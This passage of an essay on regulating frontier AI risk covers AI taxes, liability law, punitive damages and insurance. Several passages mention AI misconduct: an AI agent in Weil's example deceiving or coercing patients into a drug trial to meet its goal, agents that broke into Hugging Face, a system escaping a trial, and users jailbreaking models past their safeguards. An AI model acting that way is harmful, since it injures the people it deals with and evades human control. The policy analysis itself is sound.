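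An AI tax also needs a rule for who counts as a developer. A hospital that adapts an existing model to read its own scans has trained a model in some sense, but it did not create most of the risk. A tax that starts at a fixed model size gives companies a reason to stop just below it. Faivre and Cen suggest using how a company markets itself, so that a firm calling its product AI would owe the tax. That rule is easy to administer and would discourage exaggerated advertising, but marketing is a poor measure of how dangerous a product is.

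Some people doubt that any tax rate would be right for certain harms, because a tax on discrimination or the loss of privacy might suggest that a company may violate people's rights as long as it pays.

### Taxing chips to pay for safety research

A tax that doesn't encourage testing can still reduce risk if the government spends the revenue on safety. Charles Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models, to fund safety research. If companies bought $500 billion of GPUs a year and the tax didn't reduce their purchases, a 20% tax would raise $100 billion a year, which is the safety budget Jones called easy to justify.

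This approach suits safety work that is a public good, such as the shared testing method that no developer would fund alone. But it would not lead a developer to use the method on its own systems if doing so were expensive. A GPU tax would also fall on laboratories that use the chips to model proteins.

Even a small tax could greatly increase regulators' budgets. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress allotted up to $10 million in the 2026 financial year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. The $2 billion tax on one tested release would cover that for 200 years. Legislators would have to reserve the money for this purpose, because the government could otherwise spend it on anything.

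### The taxes on offer in 2026

American politicians proposed several AI taxes in 2026, mostly in response to electricity bills, job losses and the concentration of wealth.

| Tax | What the bill depends on | How a company could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's tax, approved by state lawmakers | Data centres' electricity use | Use less power, or build in another state |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal | Data centres' energy use | Use less power |
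| Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill | Data centres' gross revenue | Sell less computing |
| Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal | 10% of data centres' gross revenue | Sell less computing |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Half of the company's stock | Keep annual gross receipts below $200 million |
| The investor Mark Cuban's proposal | Up to 50 cents per million tokens | Generate shorter answers |

None of these taxes is lower for a safer model. Faivre and Cen describe Virginia's as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. It may well make developers pay for an external cost, the strain on the local grid, but a system that could help someone make a weapon uses no more electricity than one that couldn't. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Warren also wants her tax to address electricity costs, by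 offsetting rising household bills.

Wyden's draft has the best prospects of the federal proposals, since he will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from 2027. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures. Akin, a law firm, thinks Congress is more likely to remove existing tax breaks than to pass the whole draft. Those breaks include the research credit, and losing it could raise the cost of safety research along with other research. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) notes that Wyden has not yet set a rate but would charge the largest cloud companies more.

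Sanders's bill is the most sweeping. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) explains that the government would put half of each large AI company's stock into a fund and pay the public 5% of the fund's value each year. Sanders expects the fund to reach $7 trillion, which would pay each American about $1,000 a year, not the $1,000 a month in the article's title.

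If the government took half the developer's stock, the developer would still have a reason to skip testing, because its other shareholders would get $2 billion without the test and $1.5 billion with it, instead of $4 billion and $3 billion. The government would also get votes and board seats, which it could use to insist on testing. But it would itself earn an extra $0.5 billion whenever it let the developer skip a test.

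Cuban estimates in HeadTopics' *Collecting a Tax on AI Tokens to Manage Rapidly Growing AI Infrastructure* that his tax could raise up to $10 billion a year. It would charge 50 cents per million tokens, whether they were used to plan a cyberattack or teach algebra. In the wider debate over taxing computing power, supporters hope mainly to offset job losses, slow automation and raise money, according to Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed*.

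The closest thing to a tax on risk is an academic proposal in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) for surcharges on companies whose AI endangers the public, along with a tax credit for safety research. A credit alone would have to be large. A developer that ignores outside harm gains nothing from the $1 billion test, so the credit would have to exceed the test's full cost. If the developer had $50 billion of its own to lose in a disaster, testing would save it an expected $0.4 billion, and any credit above 60% of the test's cost would be enough.

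Politicians may prefer data-centre taxes simply because electricity use is easy to measure. US politicians also have a reason to choose taxes over other rules, because the Senate can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other legislation needs 60 of 100 votes.

### Moving to avoid the tax

Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, objects that Cuban's tax would push users towards foreign AI services. A tax on development could also push developers abroad. In the main example, the developer gains $1 billion if it stays, tests the system and pays the tax. If it could sell the untested system from a country without the tax, it would gain $4 billion minus the cost of moving, so it would leave if moving cost less than $3 billion. Its old country would lose the tax revenue and still face the 1% chance of disaster.

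Faivre and Cen note that companies can move data centres, model training and reported profits more easily than they can move their customers. A government can therefore tax AI systems where people use them, wherever the developer built them. Many governments outside the United States already collect sales taxes on foreign digital services this way.

Even then, a country can charge a developer no more than access to its market is worth to that developer. Suppose the country accounts for half of the developer's $4 billion in earnings. If the country charges the full $2 billion for a tested system, the developer gains $1 billion by testing the system and selling it everywhere, but $2 billion by selling an untested system everywhere else. The developer therefore stays out of the country, which is still exposed to the risk but doesn't get the product. If the country instead charges $0.9 billion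 for a tested system and $10 billion for an untested one, the developer gains $2.1 billion by testing and selling everywhere, so it tests. A country acting alone may therefore achieve more with a tax below the expected harm, while countries acting together could charge the full amount.

### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

So far we have assumed that the developer and the government agree about the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study what happens when they disagree. The answer depends on whether the charge is ex ante, set by the government beforehand on expected harm, or ex post, paid by the developer for harm that actually occurs. Court damages are one kind of ex-post charge.

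Suppose a developer puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% without testing and 0.02% after one round, a tenth of the government's estimates. Even if it had unlimited liability and could pay the full $1 trillion after a disaster, it would expect testing to save it only $0.8 billion. The test costs $1 billion, so the developer would skip it. Any developer that put the untested risk below 1 in 800 and expected testing to reduce it by the same proportion would do the same.

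An ex-ante tax does not always solve this. The developer owes $10 billion or $2 billion whatever it believes, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that optimism still causes problems when learning about a system requires letting some people use it.

In their model, a single developer can sell its product to *N* households over two periods. Each person's use does some harm to every household. The developer bears a share χ of that harm, set at either nothing or as much as one household bears. If *v* is what the product is worth to a user, and *h* is the expected harm that one person's use does to each household, the rules for release are:

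Developer: release if *v* ≥ χ*h*

Society: release if *v* ≥ (*N* + χ)*h*

With a million households, the developer counts at most about a millionth of the harm. The developer's optimism widens the gap, because its estimate of *h* is lower than society's.

The developer can start with a trial on part of the population. A larger trial is more likely to reveal whether the product is harmful, but if the product is harmful, a larger trial also does more harm. After the trial, the developer either sells to everyone or withdraws the product.

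Suppose the product is worth $100 to each user in each period, and the developer bears none of the harm. Society thinks there is a 40% chance that the product is harmless and a 60% chance that each user does about $333 of harm to others, so the expected harm is $200 per user. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that it is harmless. A trial on a share *m* of the population has a √*m* chance of revealing whether the product is harmful, so a 4% trial has a 20% chance.

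Each person in the trial costs society an expected $100. Learning the truth is worth $40 a head, because there is a 40% chance that everyone can then enjoy a harmless $100 product. Society's gain per head is therefore:

40√*m* – 100*m*

It is highest when the trial covers 4% of the population.

| Policy | Share using the product in the first period | Society's gain per head |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 100% | –$200 |
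| Ex-post charge for actual harm | 100% | –$60 |
| Ex-ante charge for expected harm | 16% | $0 |
| Trial limited to 4%, then approval or withdrawal | 4% | $4 |

Under the ex-post charge, the developer expects to pay only $67 a user, so it sells to everyone at once. If it had shared society's view, it would have expected to pay $200 a user and chosen the 4% trial voluntarily. Ex-post charges therefore work in this model when the developer and society hold the same beliefs.

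Under the ex-ante charge, the developer pays $200 a user in the first period, and the government sets a new charge once it sees the results. The developer loses $100 on each person in the trial, as society does. But the developer thinks good news is twice as likely as society does, so it values the information twice as much and runs a trial four times as large as society would choose. By society's estimate, the extra harm cancels the whole benefit of learning.

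The government could correct this by charging $300 a user if it knew what the developer believed. Asking wouldn't help, because every developer would claim to be worried to get the lower rate. And $300 would be too much for a developer that shared society's view, and would lead it to run a trial on only 1% of the population.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the size of the trial, then use the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. With no charge to pay, both optimistic and cautious developers would rather sell to more than 4% of the population, so both run the largest trial the regulator allows. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know whether a developer is optimistic or cautious.

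### How badly does the tax do?

In this model, the ex-ante tax leads to the wrong decision only about the size of the trial. Once the trial is over, a tax can produce the right decision by charging nothing for a product that does more good than harm and taking all the revenue from one that doesn't.

Even that mistake can be small. Suppose half of developers are optimists and half share society's view. A single tax of about $267 a user would lead to trials of about 5.8% by the optimists and 1.4% by the others. The average gain would be $3.60 a head, compared with $4 under the limit. The tax could do worse if beliefs varied more, or if the government had no idea how many developers were optimists.

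The result also applies only to taxes at a constant rate per user. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that takes all of a developer's revenue unless its trial is exactly the right size. That tax works as well as the limit because it effectively imposes the limit.

The economist Joshua Gans is more favourable to charges. His *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) studies a society choosing between two lines of research, either of which may turn out to be harmful, and finds that liability after the event often works better than restrictions beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues report that in the journal version, published in 2025, a regulator free to set any ex-ante tax can reach the best outcome. They attribute the difference from their own result to beliefs, which in their model are private and vary between developers. The trial example supports this explanation.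 If everyone agrees that the product has a 40% chance of being harmless, a $200 tax leads to the 4% trial and the full $4 gain. Which model fits better depends on how much developers and regulators disagree.

Some disagreement seems likely. People who think a technology will be disastrous seldom found companies to build it, so those who do are likely to be optimists. But developers know their systems better than anyone else, and some of their apparent optimism may reflect that knowledge. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that ex-post charges work well when developers are much better informed and the two sides mostly agree.

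### Who is right about the risk?

Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's beliefs. This treats the regulator's estimate of the danger as correct, so the regulator can never count as too cautious. If the developer is right instead, selling to everyone at once is worth about $113 per person and the 4% trial only $17, so the limit costs society $96 per person. If the regulator is right, the limit saves $64 per person compared with the ex-post charge. Someone unsure which of them to believe should prefer the limit only if they think the regulator is more than 60% likely to be right.

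For a product whose worst outcome was extinction, the potential loss from trusting a mistaken optimist would be much larger, so it would be worth obeying a far less reliable regulator. The model also fits such products badly because it assumes that a trial on 4% of people does 4% of the harm. A system that escaped from a trial could do as much damage as one on general release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before the AI model responsible had any customers. When a release cannot be reversed, trials serve no purpose in the model, and the best policy is to allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

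The regulator must also know what the product is worth, how fast a trial produces information and how to read the results, and it must act on those results. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may capture their regulator and shape the rules to suit themselves. A captured regulator could approve a dangerous product or use endless trials to keep out a rival. A wrong approval leaves the developer no reason to be careful unless it also faces damages. Companies also lobby for tax exemptions, but even a tax set at the wrong rate gives developers some reason to be careful.

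The model also assumes that the developer is a monopolist that charges each user everything the product is worth to them. It therefore receives the whole benefit of a release, unlike the developer with $2 billion in earnings, which gave up a worthwhile release because its users kept most of the benefit. Real AI companies can't set a different price for every user, so a tax equal to expected harm would sometimes stop worthwhile releases even if everyone agreed about the risk.

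Guerreiro and colleagues do relax another assumption, that users take into account any harm a product does to them. If a chatbot slowly weakens its users' memories and they don't notice, they will pay too much for it, and the developer will release it too readily. A tax on harm to outsiders would not cover this harm, but a regulator deciding whether to approve the chatbot could consider it.

### Prices against quantities

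A limit on the size of a trial is a quantity rule, and a tax is a price. In 1974, Weitzman compared the two for a regulator that does not know how much compliance will cost companies.

Suppose the tenth week of testing prevents $10 million of harm and costs $10 million on average, but costs may turn out to be $2 million a week higher or lower. Only the developer knows which. The regulator can require ten weeks, or pay the developer $10 million for each week of testing and let it choose how long to test. The efficient amount of testing is 9.2 weeks if costs are high and 10.8 if they are low.

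| | Benefit of each extra week falls by $2m, cost rises by $0.5m | Benefit of each extra week falls by $0.5m, cost rises by $2m |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks tested under the rule | 10 | 10 |
| Weeks tested under the price | 6 or 14 | 9 or 11 |
| Average loss under the rule | $0.8m | $0.8m |
| Average loss under the price | $12.8m | $0.05m |

When the cost of an extra week barely rises, a small surprise in costs makes the developer do far too little testing or far too much. If the benefit also falls steeply, those errors are expensive, so the rule is better. When the cost rises steeply, the developer stays close to ten weeks under either policy, and the price lets it adjust in the right direction. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the price over the rule is:

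Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) ÷ 2*C*″²

Here σ² is the variance of the surprise in costs, *B*″ is the (negative) slope of the marginal benefit, and *C*″ is the slope of the marginal cost. The price works better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit.

A testing rule therefore makes most sense where danger rises sharply once precautions fall below some level. Security against the theft of a dangerous model may be one such case, since partial security may not stop any thieves. A charge is better where each extra precaution prevents about as much harm as the last, as with precautions against many small frauds, and where the cost of precautions varies in ways the regulator can't see.

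Weitzman's comparison uses a single fixed price. A tax on assessed risk does better if each week lowers the bill by exactly the harm it prevents, because the developer will then choose 9.2 or 10.8 weeks by itself. But the regulator must know how much harm each week prevents, which is what it is least likely to know about AI.

*Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), which shares its title with Weitzman's paper, considers a regulator in a similar position. The regulator knows the average benefit of a precaution and how its cost varies, but not how benefit and cost are related. If it wants the policy with the best worst case, it should choose a quantity rule. Under a fixed price, developers of the most dangerous systems would take the fewest precautions if those systems were also the most expensive to make safe. If the dangerous systems were instead the cheapest to fix, a price would work very well,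 so a regulator that cares about average results might still choose it.

Charges have two further advantages. They can spare systems for which testing costs more than the harm it would prevent. If a translation program has only a 0.01% chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster, the $1 billion test would prevent $0.08 billion of expected harm. A developer facing a tax would skip the test and pay $0.1 billion, while a uniform rule would waste most of the $1 billion. Charges also reward new precautions. After one round of testing, the developer in the main example still owes $2 billion, so it would pay $0.5 billion for a new method that halved the remaining risk. Under a rule that requires only one round, it would have no reason to look for one.

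### Speed limits and sandboxes

Quantity limits can rise over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a regulator that doesn't know how people will learn about a technology. They may learn by using it, as in Gans's work on adoption, or by waiting, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the best worst-case guarantee comes from a cap on how fast use of the technology can grow. Among policies with that guarantee, this cap is the only one the regulator would never later want to abandon. If a regulator let the number of users double every three months, for instance, a product that started with 1% of the population could reach everyone in about 20 months, and its developer could stop sooner if something went wrong.

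*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, studies regulation that works regardless of how developers learn. It supports sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which the regulator adjusts the limit on users as evidence arrives. Britain's financial regulator introduced sandboxes in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 regulators that have since copied the idea. They also describe Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary trial of this kind.

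The European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes in Article 57 and for testing in real-world conditions in Article 60. Developers enter the sandboxes by choice, whereas in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the regulator requires a trial for risky products and then decides whether to allow them. Optimistic developers, the kind the researchers worry about, have the least reason to volunteer. Guerreiro and colleagues see Europe's approach as close to the one they recommend, and contrast it with America's greater reliance on lawsuits after the event, but the voluntary sandboxes make the resemblance looser than they suggest.

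Making trials compulsory would bring the Act closer to the model, but it would also require regulators who can judge the results. A government that doubted its own judgment could require a limited trial and then charge developers for the remaining risk. The trial would stop an optimistic developer from selling to everyone at once, and the charge would give every developer a reason to keep making its system safer after approval.

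## Charging for risk through liability law and compulsory insurance

A tax on risk requires someone to estimate the chance of a disaster before it happens. A court that awards damages afterwards usually has an easier task, because it can see what the harm was. A developer that expects to pay damages for a disaster will count the risk as a cost, as it would a tax, but it pays only if the disaster happens. Most of the relevant law is tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them even where there is no contract.

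### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, the developer pays for the harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays regardless of how careful it was. One common test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, though *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that this test is disputed. By that test, the developer in the main example would be negligent if it skipped the first round of testing, which costs less than the harm it prevents, but not if it skipped the second, which costs more.

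A developer rich enough to pay for any harm it causes will test once under either strict liability or negligence. The developer bears the $2 billion of expected harm that remains after testing under strict liability, while outsiders bear it under negligence. This difference affects what the developer chooses to release. Suppose two systems would each earn the developer $2 billion, but only one gives its users a further $6 billion of benefit.

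| | Society's gain if the developer tests and releases | Developer's gain under negligence | Developer's gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users gain $6bn more than they pay | $5bn | $1bn | –$1bn |
| Users gain nothing more than they pay | –$1bn | $1bn | –$1bn |

Negligence would allow both systems and strict liability would block both, so each rule gets one of them wrong. Economists who favour strict liability would correct its mistake by subsidising the external benefits. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a general subsidy would work. For example, a developer decides how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses such an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often, and a general grant for AI development won't change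 that. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers, which no government is likely to manage.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI, thinks negligence law has a larger gap. A victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and in his view courts don't count "not building the system" as one. On that view, a developer isn't negligent for releasing a model that nobody knows how to make safe. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat a release as careless in itself. In 2014, for instance, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He concedes that judges sometimes refuse to second-guess such decisions, just as they wouldn't question a lorry driver's choice to take a longer route for the view. Much of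 the case for strict liability therefore depends on how judges will rule, and they have so far decided very few AI cases.

Strict liability is easier for a court to apply, because the court doesn't need to know what testing costs or how well it works. Negligence works better when the developer can't pay full damages because, as Shavell argued, careful developers owe nothing. Ramakrishnan adds that, under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good safety practice might save the firm from ruin. Negligence suits also reveal internal decisions. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before Google.

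Ramakrishnan's proposal would narrow the difference between the two rules by letting a jury infer negligence without further proof when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by urging a user to commit suicide. A developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken care.

### Harm that passes through other people

Both rules require proof that the developer's system caused the harm. Suppose hackers broke into 100 hospitals in the year before a new model came out and 130 in the year after. The model probably caused 30 of the break-ins, but nobody can tell which. Each hospital can show only a 23% chance that the model was responsible. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so the developer pays nothing. If the number had risen to 250, the chance would be 60%, and the developer might have to pay for all 250 break-ins after causing 150. Awarding each hospital a share of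 its loss equal to the chance that the model was responsible would give the right total, but courts have done this only in a few kinds of case.

According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a developer might argue that a user who jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) has broken the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. The article would allow this defence only when the attack was sophisticated, since otherwise a developer could install weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them.

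Making developers pay for all misuse would go too far the other way. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one of its students goes on to steal from cryptocurrency accounts. Few people would hold the developer responsible, just as few would blame a good textbook's publisher. Liability for misuse is a harder problem with open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. If developers owed damages for every resulting crime, they would probably stop publishing capable models, including models like the one that helped Hugging Face contain its break-in. A negligence rule lets a court weigh those benefits, though a jury that has just heard from the victim may misjudge them.

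Businesses that build on a model can share liability for its errors. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that charging the operator of an AI system for its errors can be worthwhile only if it makes the operator monitor the system. In practice, liability often depends on contracts. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complains that frontier developers routinely use them to pass liability to customers who can do little to test the underlying model.

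American negligence law protects people mainly against physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan writes that if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. He thinks courts should close this gap by requiring developers to take care that their agents don't do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

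### Weil's proposal

Even if plaintiffs could prove every case, courts could not collect $1 trillion from a company with $50 billion, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil takes the view that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for developers to pay for. He would make developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. When smaller accidents occurred, he would also charge developers for the risk of these catastrophes.

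Suppose that for every $1 trillion disaster there are 100 smaller accidents with the same origin, each doing $10 million of damage. After a disaster, the developer could pay only $50 billion, leaving $950 billion unpaid. For each smaller accident, Weil would add a hundredth of that unpaid amount, $9.5 billion, as punitive damages, which are damages charged on top of compensation.

| | Without testing | After one round |
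|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.2% |
| Smaller accidents expected | 1 | 0.2 |
| Expected punitive damages | $9.5bn | $1.9bn |
| Expected payment after a disaster | $0.5bn | $0.1bn |
| **Total** | **$10bn** | **$2bn** |

The totals, which leave out the few million dollars of ordinary compensation, equal the tax on expected harm in the previous section. The developer chooses to test because testing saves it $8 billion.

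Real accidents vary in size and in how much they reveal about worse dangers. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the amount *S* that each plaintiff should receive:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

Here *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm the system could be expected to do. The last fraction compares how closely this kind of accident is connected with catastrophe, *E*ₚ, with the average for all the system's accidents, *E*ₐ. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%.

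Weil's example is an AI agent that deceives or coerces patients into joining a drug trial because it can't find enough volunteers. The agent has shown that it will harm people to reach a goal, and a more capable agent with the same flaw might do so on a much larger scale. A patient hurt in that trial would therefore receive more in damages than someone whose loss came from a rounding error in the same system.

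### What could go wrong with it

The proposal depends on warning accidents. If there were only ten for each disaster, the developer would have to be charged $95 billion for each one, which is more than it owns. Its expected bill for the untested system would fall from $10 billion to about $5.5 billion. If there were no warning accidents, the bill would be $0.5 billion, the same as without the proposal. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the scheme would work poorly if warning accidents were rare, or if developers expected them to be.

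Developers would also have a reason to make small accidents rare. Preventing nine in ten of them, while doing nothing about the disaster, would save this developer about $4.5 billion. The formula partly guards against this, because *N* stays the same and is split between fewer cases. But that protection fails once the award for a single case exceeds what the company can pay. For extinction, valued earlier at $80,000 trillion, a chance of 1 in 1.6 million is enough to use up the developer's whole $50 billion.

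Someone must also estimate *N*. Weil suggests that experts test whether a model could cause a catastrophe by each route and how likely it would be to do so. If there were a 5% chance that it could and a 20% chance that it then would, the risk from that route would be 1%. Evaluators can't yet measure either probability reliably. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to improvise estimates that vary widely, and suspects that developers would find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. A regulator setting a tax would face the same uncertainty, but it would at least publish a single rate in advance.

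American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. Weil's award in the example is 950 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, less than 1% of what the scheme requires. In 2007 the court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and the hypothetical victims of a disaster that never happened are clearly outside it. Weil acknowledges that no precedent bases such awards on unrealised risks, and that present law reserves them for malicious or reckless conduct. He thinks legislation is the likelier route. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it would still be bound by the Supreme Court's rulings on due process.

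Liability could also deter useful development. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccines, where liability probably drove manufacturers out of a market that did enormous good, and research revived after Congress shielded them. *How Should AI Liability Work?* argues that American juries often find products dangerous after expert regulators have judged them safe. Adding billions of dollars to each award would make such mistakes very expensive.

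Ramakrishnan's deepest worry, which applies to every form of liability, is that when a developer investigates its model and finds a danger, it creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. The threat of lawsuits may therefore discourage research that everyone else depends on, so he wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work beforehand. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the idea that lawsuits should merely fill gaps until such regulation arrives.

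### Paying more than the harm

In *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024), the economists Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua reach a conclusion close to Weil's from a different argument. They model products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents and might also cause a disaster too large for companies to be held fully liable. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can improve matters by discouraging them from giving the AI too much autonomy, even when it reduces spending on research.

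Suppose each extra hour of self-driving causes $2 of ordinary harm and $1 of expected harm from a disaster that nobody could compensate. If the company pays $3 for every $2 of ordinary harm, it takes the full cost of self-driving into account. It also has the right incentive to do research that halves both dangers, because this would save the company $1.50 an hour, the same amount it would save society. But research that removed only the danger of disaster would save society $1 an hour and the company nothing.

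In the version of their paper published by The Economic Journal in 2026, Chen and Hua find that liability can't produce a fully efficient outcome when research is aimed only at the extreme risk. Direct regulation of that risk can do better in this case. Weil's formula would in principle reward such research, because it lowers *N*, but only if juries noticed the improvement. Damages for ordinary accidents are therefore worst at encouraging the work most relevant to catastrophe.

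### What insurers would have to do

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company would have to persuade an insurer to cover it before it could train or release a powerful system. This would help with developers who are sincerely optimistic about the risk, because the insurer would set the premium by its own estimate of the danger. The insurance has to be compulsory because, as Shavell showed, a company has little reason to insure against losses larger than it could ever pay.

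Compulsory insurance would improve safety only if insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones, kept checking after selling the policy, and charged careful developers less or refused to cover careless ones. An insurer must also stand to lose enough for the lower premium to justify the developer's spending on safety. A $1 billion test would cut the expected payout on a $10 billion policy by $80 million. The saving on the premium would justify the test only if the policy covered at least $125 billion, far more than today's market could supply. A government that required that much cover now would in effect be banning the system.

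Punitive damages would make smaller policies more useful, because a $10 billion policy could pay the whole $9.5 billion award for a warning accident. Premiums would then reflect the risk of catastrophe. However, California and some other states don't let insurers cover punitive damages, on the grounds that wrongdoers should pay their own penalties. Weil's two proposals would work together there only if the law changed.

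Other investors could supply some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors put up money in advance, earn extra interest and lose their stake if a specified disaster happens. On a $10 billion bond with a 1% annual chance of disaster, they would want at least $100 million a year for taking the risk. If testing cut the chance to 0.2%, they would want about $20 million. The bond guarantees that the money exists, but it gives the developer the same small incentive as an insurance policy of equal size.

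A proposal published by Lawfare would instead make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could pay. Suppose ten developers have $50 billion each, and a $1 billion test by one of them cuts the chance of losing the combined $500 billion by 0.8 percentage points. Under joint liability, the test saves the group an expected $4 billion, so the other nine have good reason to insist on it or even pay for it. They would need access to their rival's laboratory to check that the test was done properly, which is awkward between competitors. The American nuclear industry has had an arrangement of this kind for half a century.

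### The nuclear precedent

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to persuade private companies to build nuclear reactors. Insurers would cover only $60 million for each accident, and companies refused to risk everything they owned on damages above that amount. The government therefore promised another $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million. Starting in 1975, Congress replaced the government's share with money from the industry. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

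| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 million | Insurers of the damaged plant | $500m |
| From there to the cap | Every operator of a large reactor, after the accident | Up to about $166m a reactor, or nearly $16bn from about 95 reactors |
| Above the cap of roughly $16bn | Nobody, unless Congress acts | Not specified |

Operators pay their shares in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year for each reactor, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for the last of the money. In return, the cover pays for harm whether the operator or one of its suppliers was to blame, and in the most serious accidents operators give up the defence that they were not at fault. Insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, for claims from Three Mile Island, the worst American accident, and the industry has never used the shared layer.

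Critics call the cap a subsidy because an accident could cost far more than $16 billion. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion. The subsidy's value depends almost entirely on how likely such an accident is. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of a $190 billion accident, the uncovered $174 billion amounts to an expected cost of $1.7 million per reactor each year. At 1 in a million, it is $174,000. Published estimates differ by even more. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor each year. A later correction of their method reduced that to about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was $600,000.

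Defenders of the Act answer that bankruptcy would cap liability anyway. Without the Act, an operator worth $5 billion could pay no more than $5 billion. Under it, victims can collect three times as much without proving who was careless. This is a strong argument about compensation but a weaker one about safety, because once the $500 million of insurance runs out, the operator that caused the accident owes the same for each reactor as operators on the other side of the country. The operator still has a considerable incentive to prevent accidents because it would lose its own power station, and a federal regulator can shut it down.

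The government's original cover did even less to reward care. Trout explains that the government charged each plant a fee based on its maximum power output, so a careless operator paid as much as a careful one with a reactor of the same size.

### A government backstop for AI

Some in the AI industry want the US government to take on part of their liability, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Several of the reasons given in 1957 apply again. Insurers offer too little cover, the government wants the industry to grow, and it would probably help the victims after a disaster whatever it had promised.

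The price of the backstop matters more than its size. If the government covers all damages above $10 billion for free, testing saves a developer worth $2 trillion only $80 million in expected damages, instead of $8 billion. The developer then has no reason to spend $1 billion on testing unless it fears for its reputation. If the government instead charges a fee equal to its own expected loss, testing again saves the developer about $8 billion.

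Trout proposes a compulsory scheme of this second sort, with a fee for each large training run, and describes it as effectively a Pigouvian tax. To set the fees, the government would survey independent experts and the developers themselves, and pay more for answers that proved more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, respondents who expect most of the others to be honest would then do best by answering honestly. Developers would still gain from understating the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's answers when calculating its own fee and fining companies that collude.

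The fees would pay for shared safety research through a matching formula, under which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If ten developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $100 million, with the government adding $90 million. If one developer gave $10 million, the government would add nothing. The match is larger in the first case because contributions from ten developers are evidence that the research is a public good. Trout wants more evidence that either mechanism works in practice, and notes that no government could pay claims after an extinction. The fee could still discourage developers from risking extinction, as a tax would.

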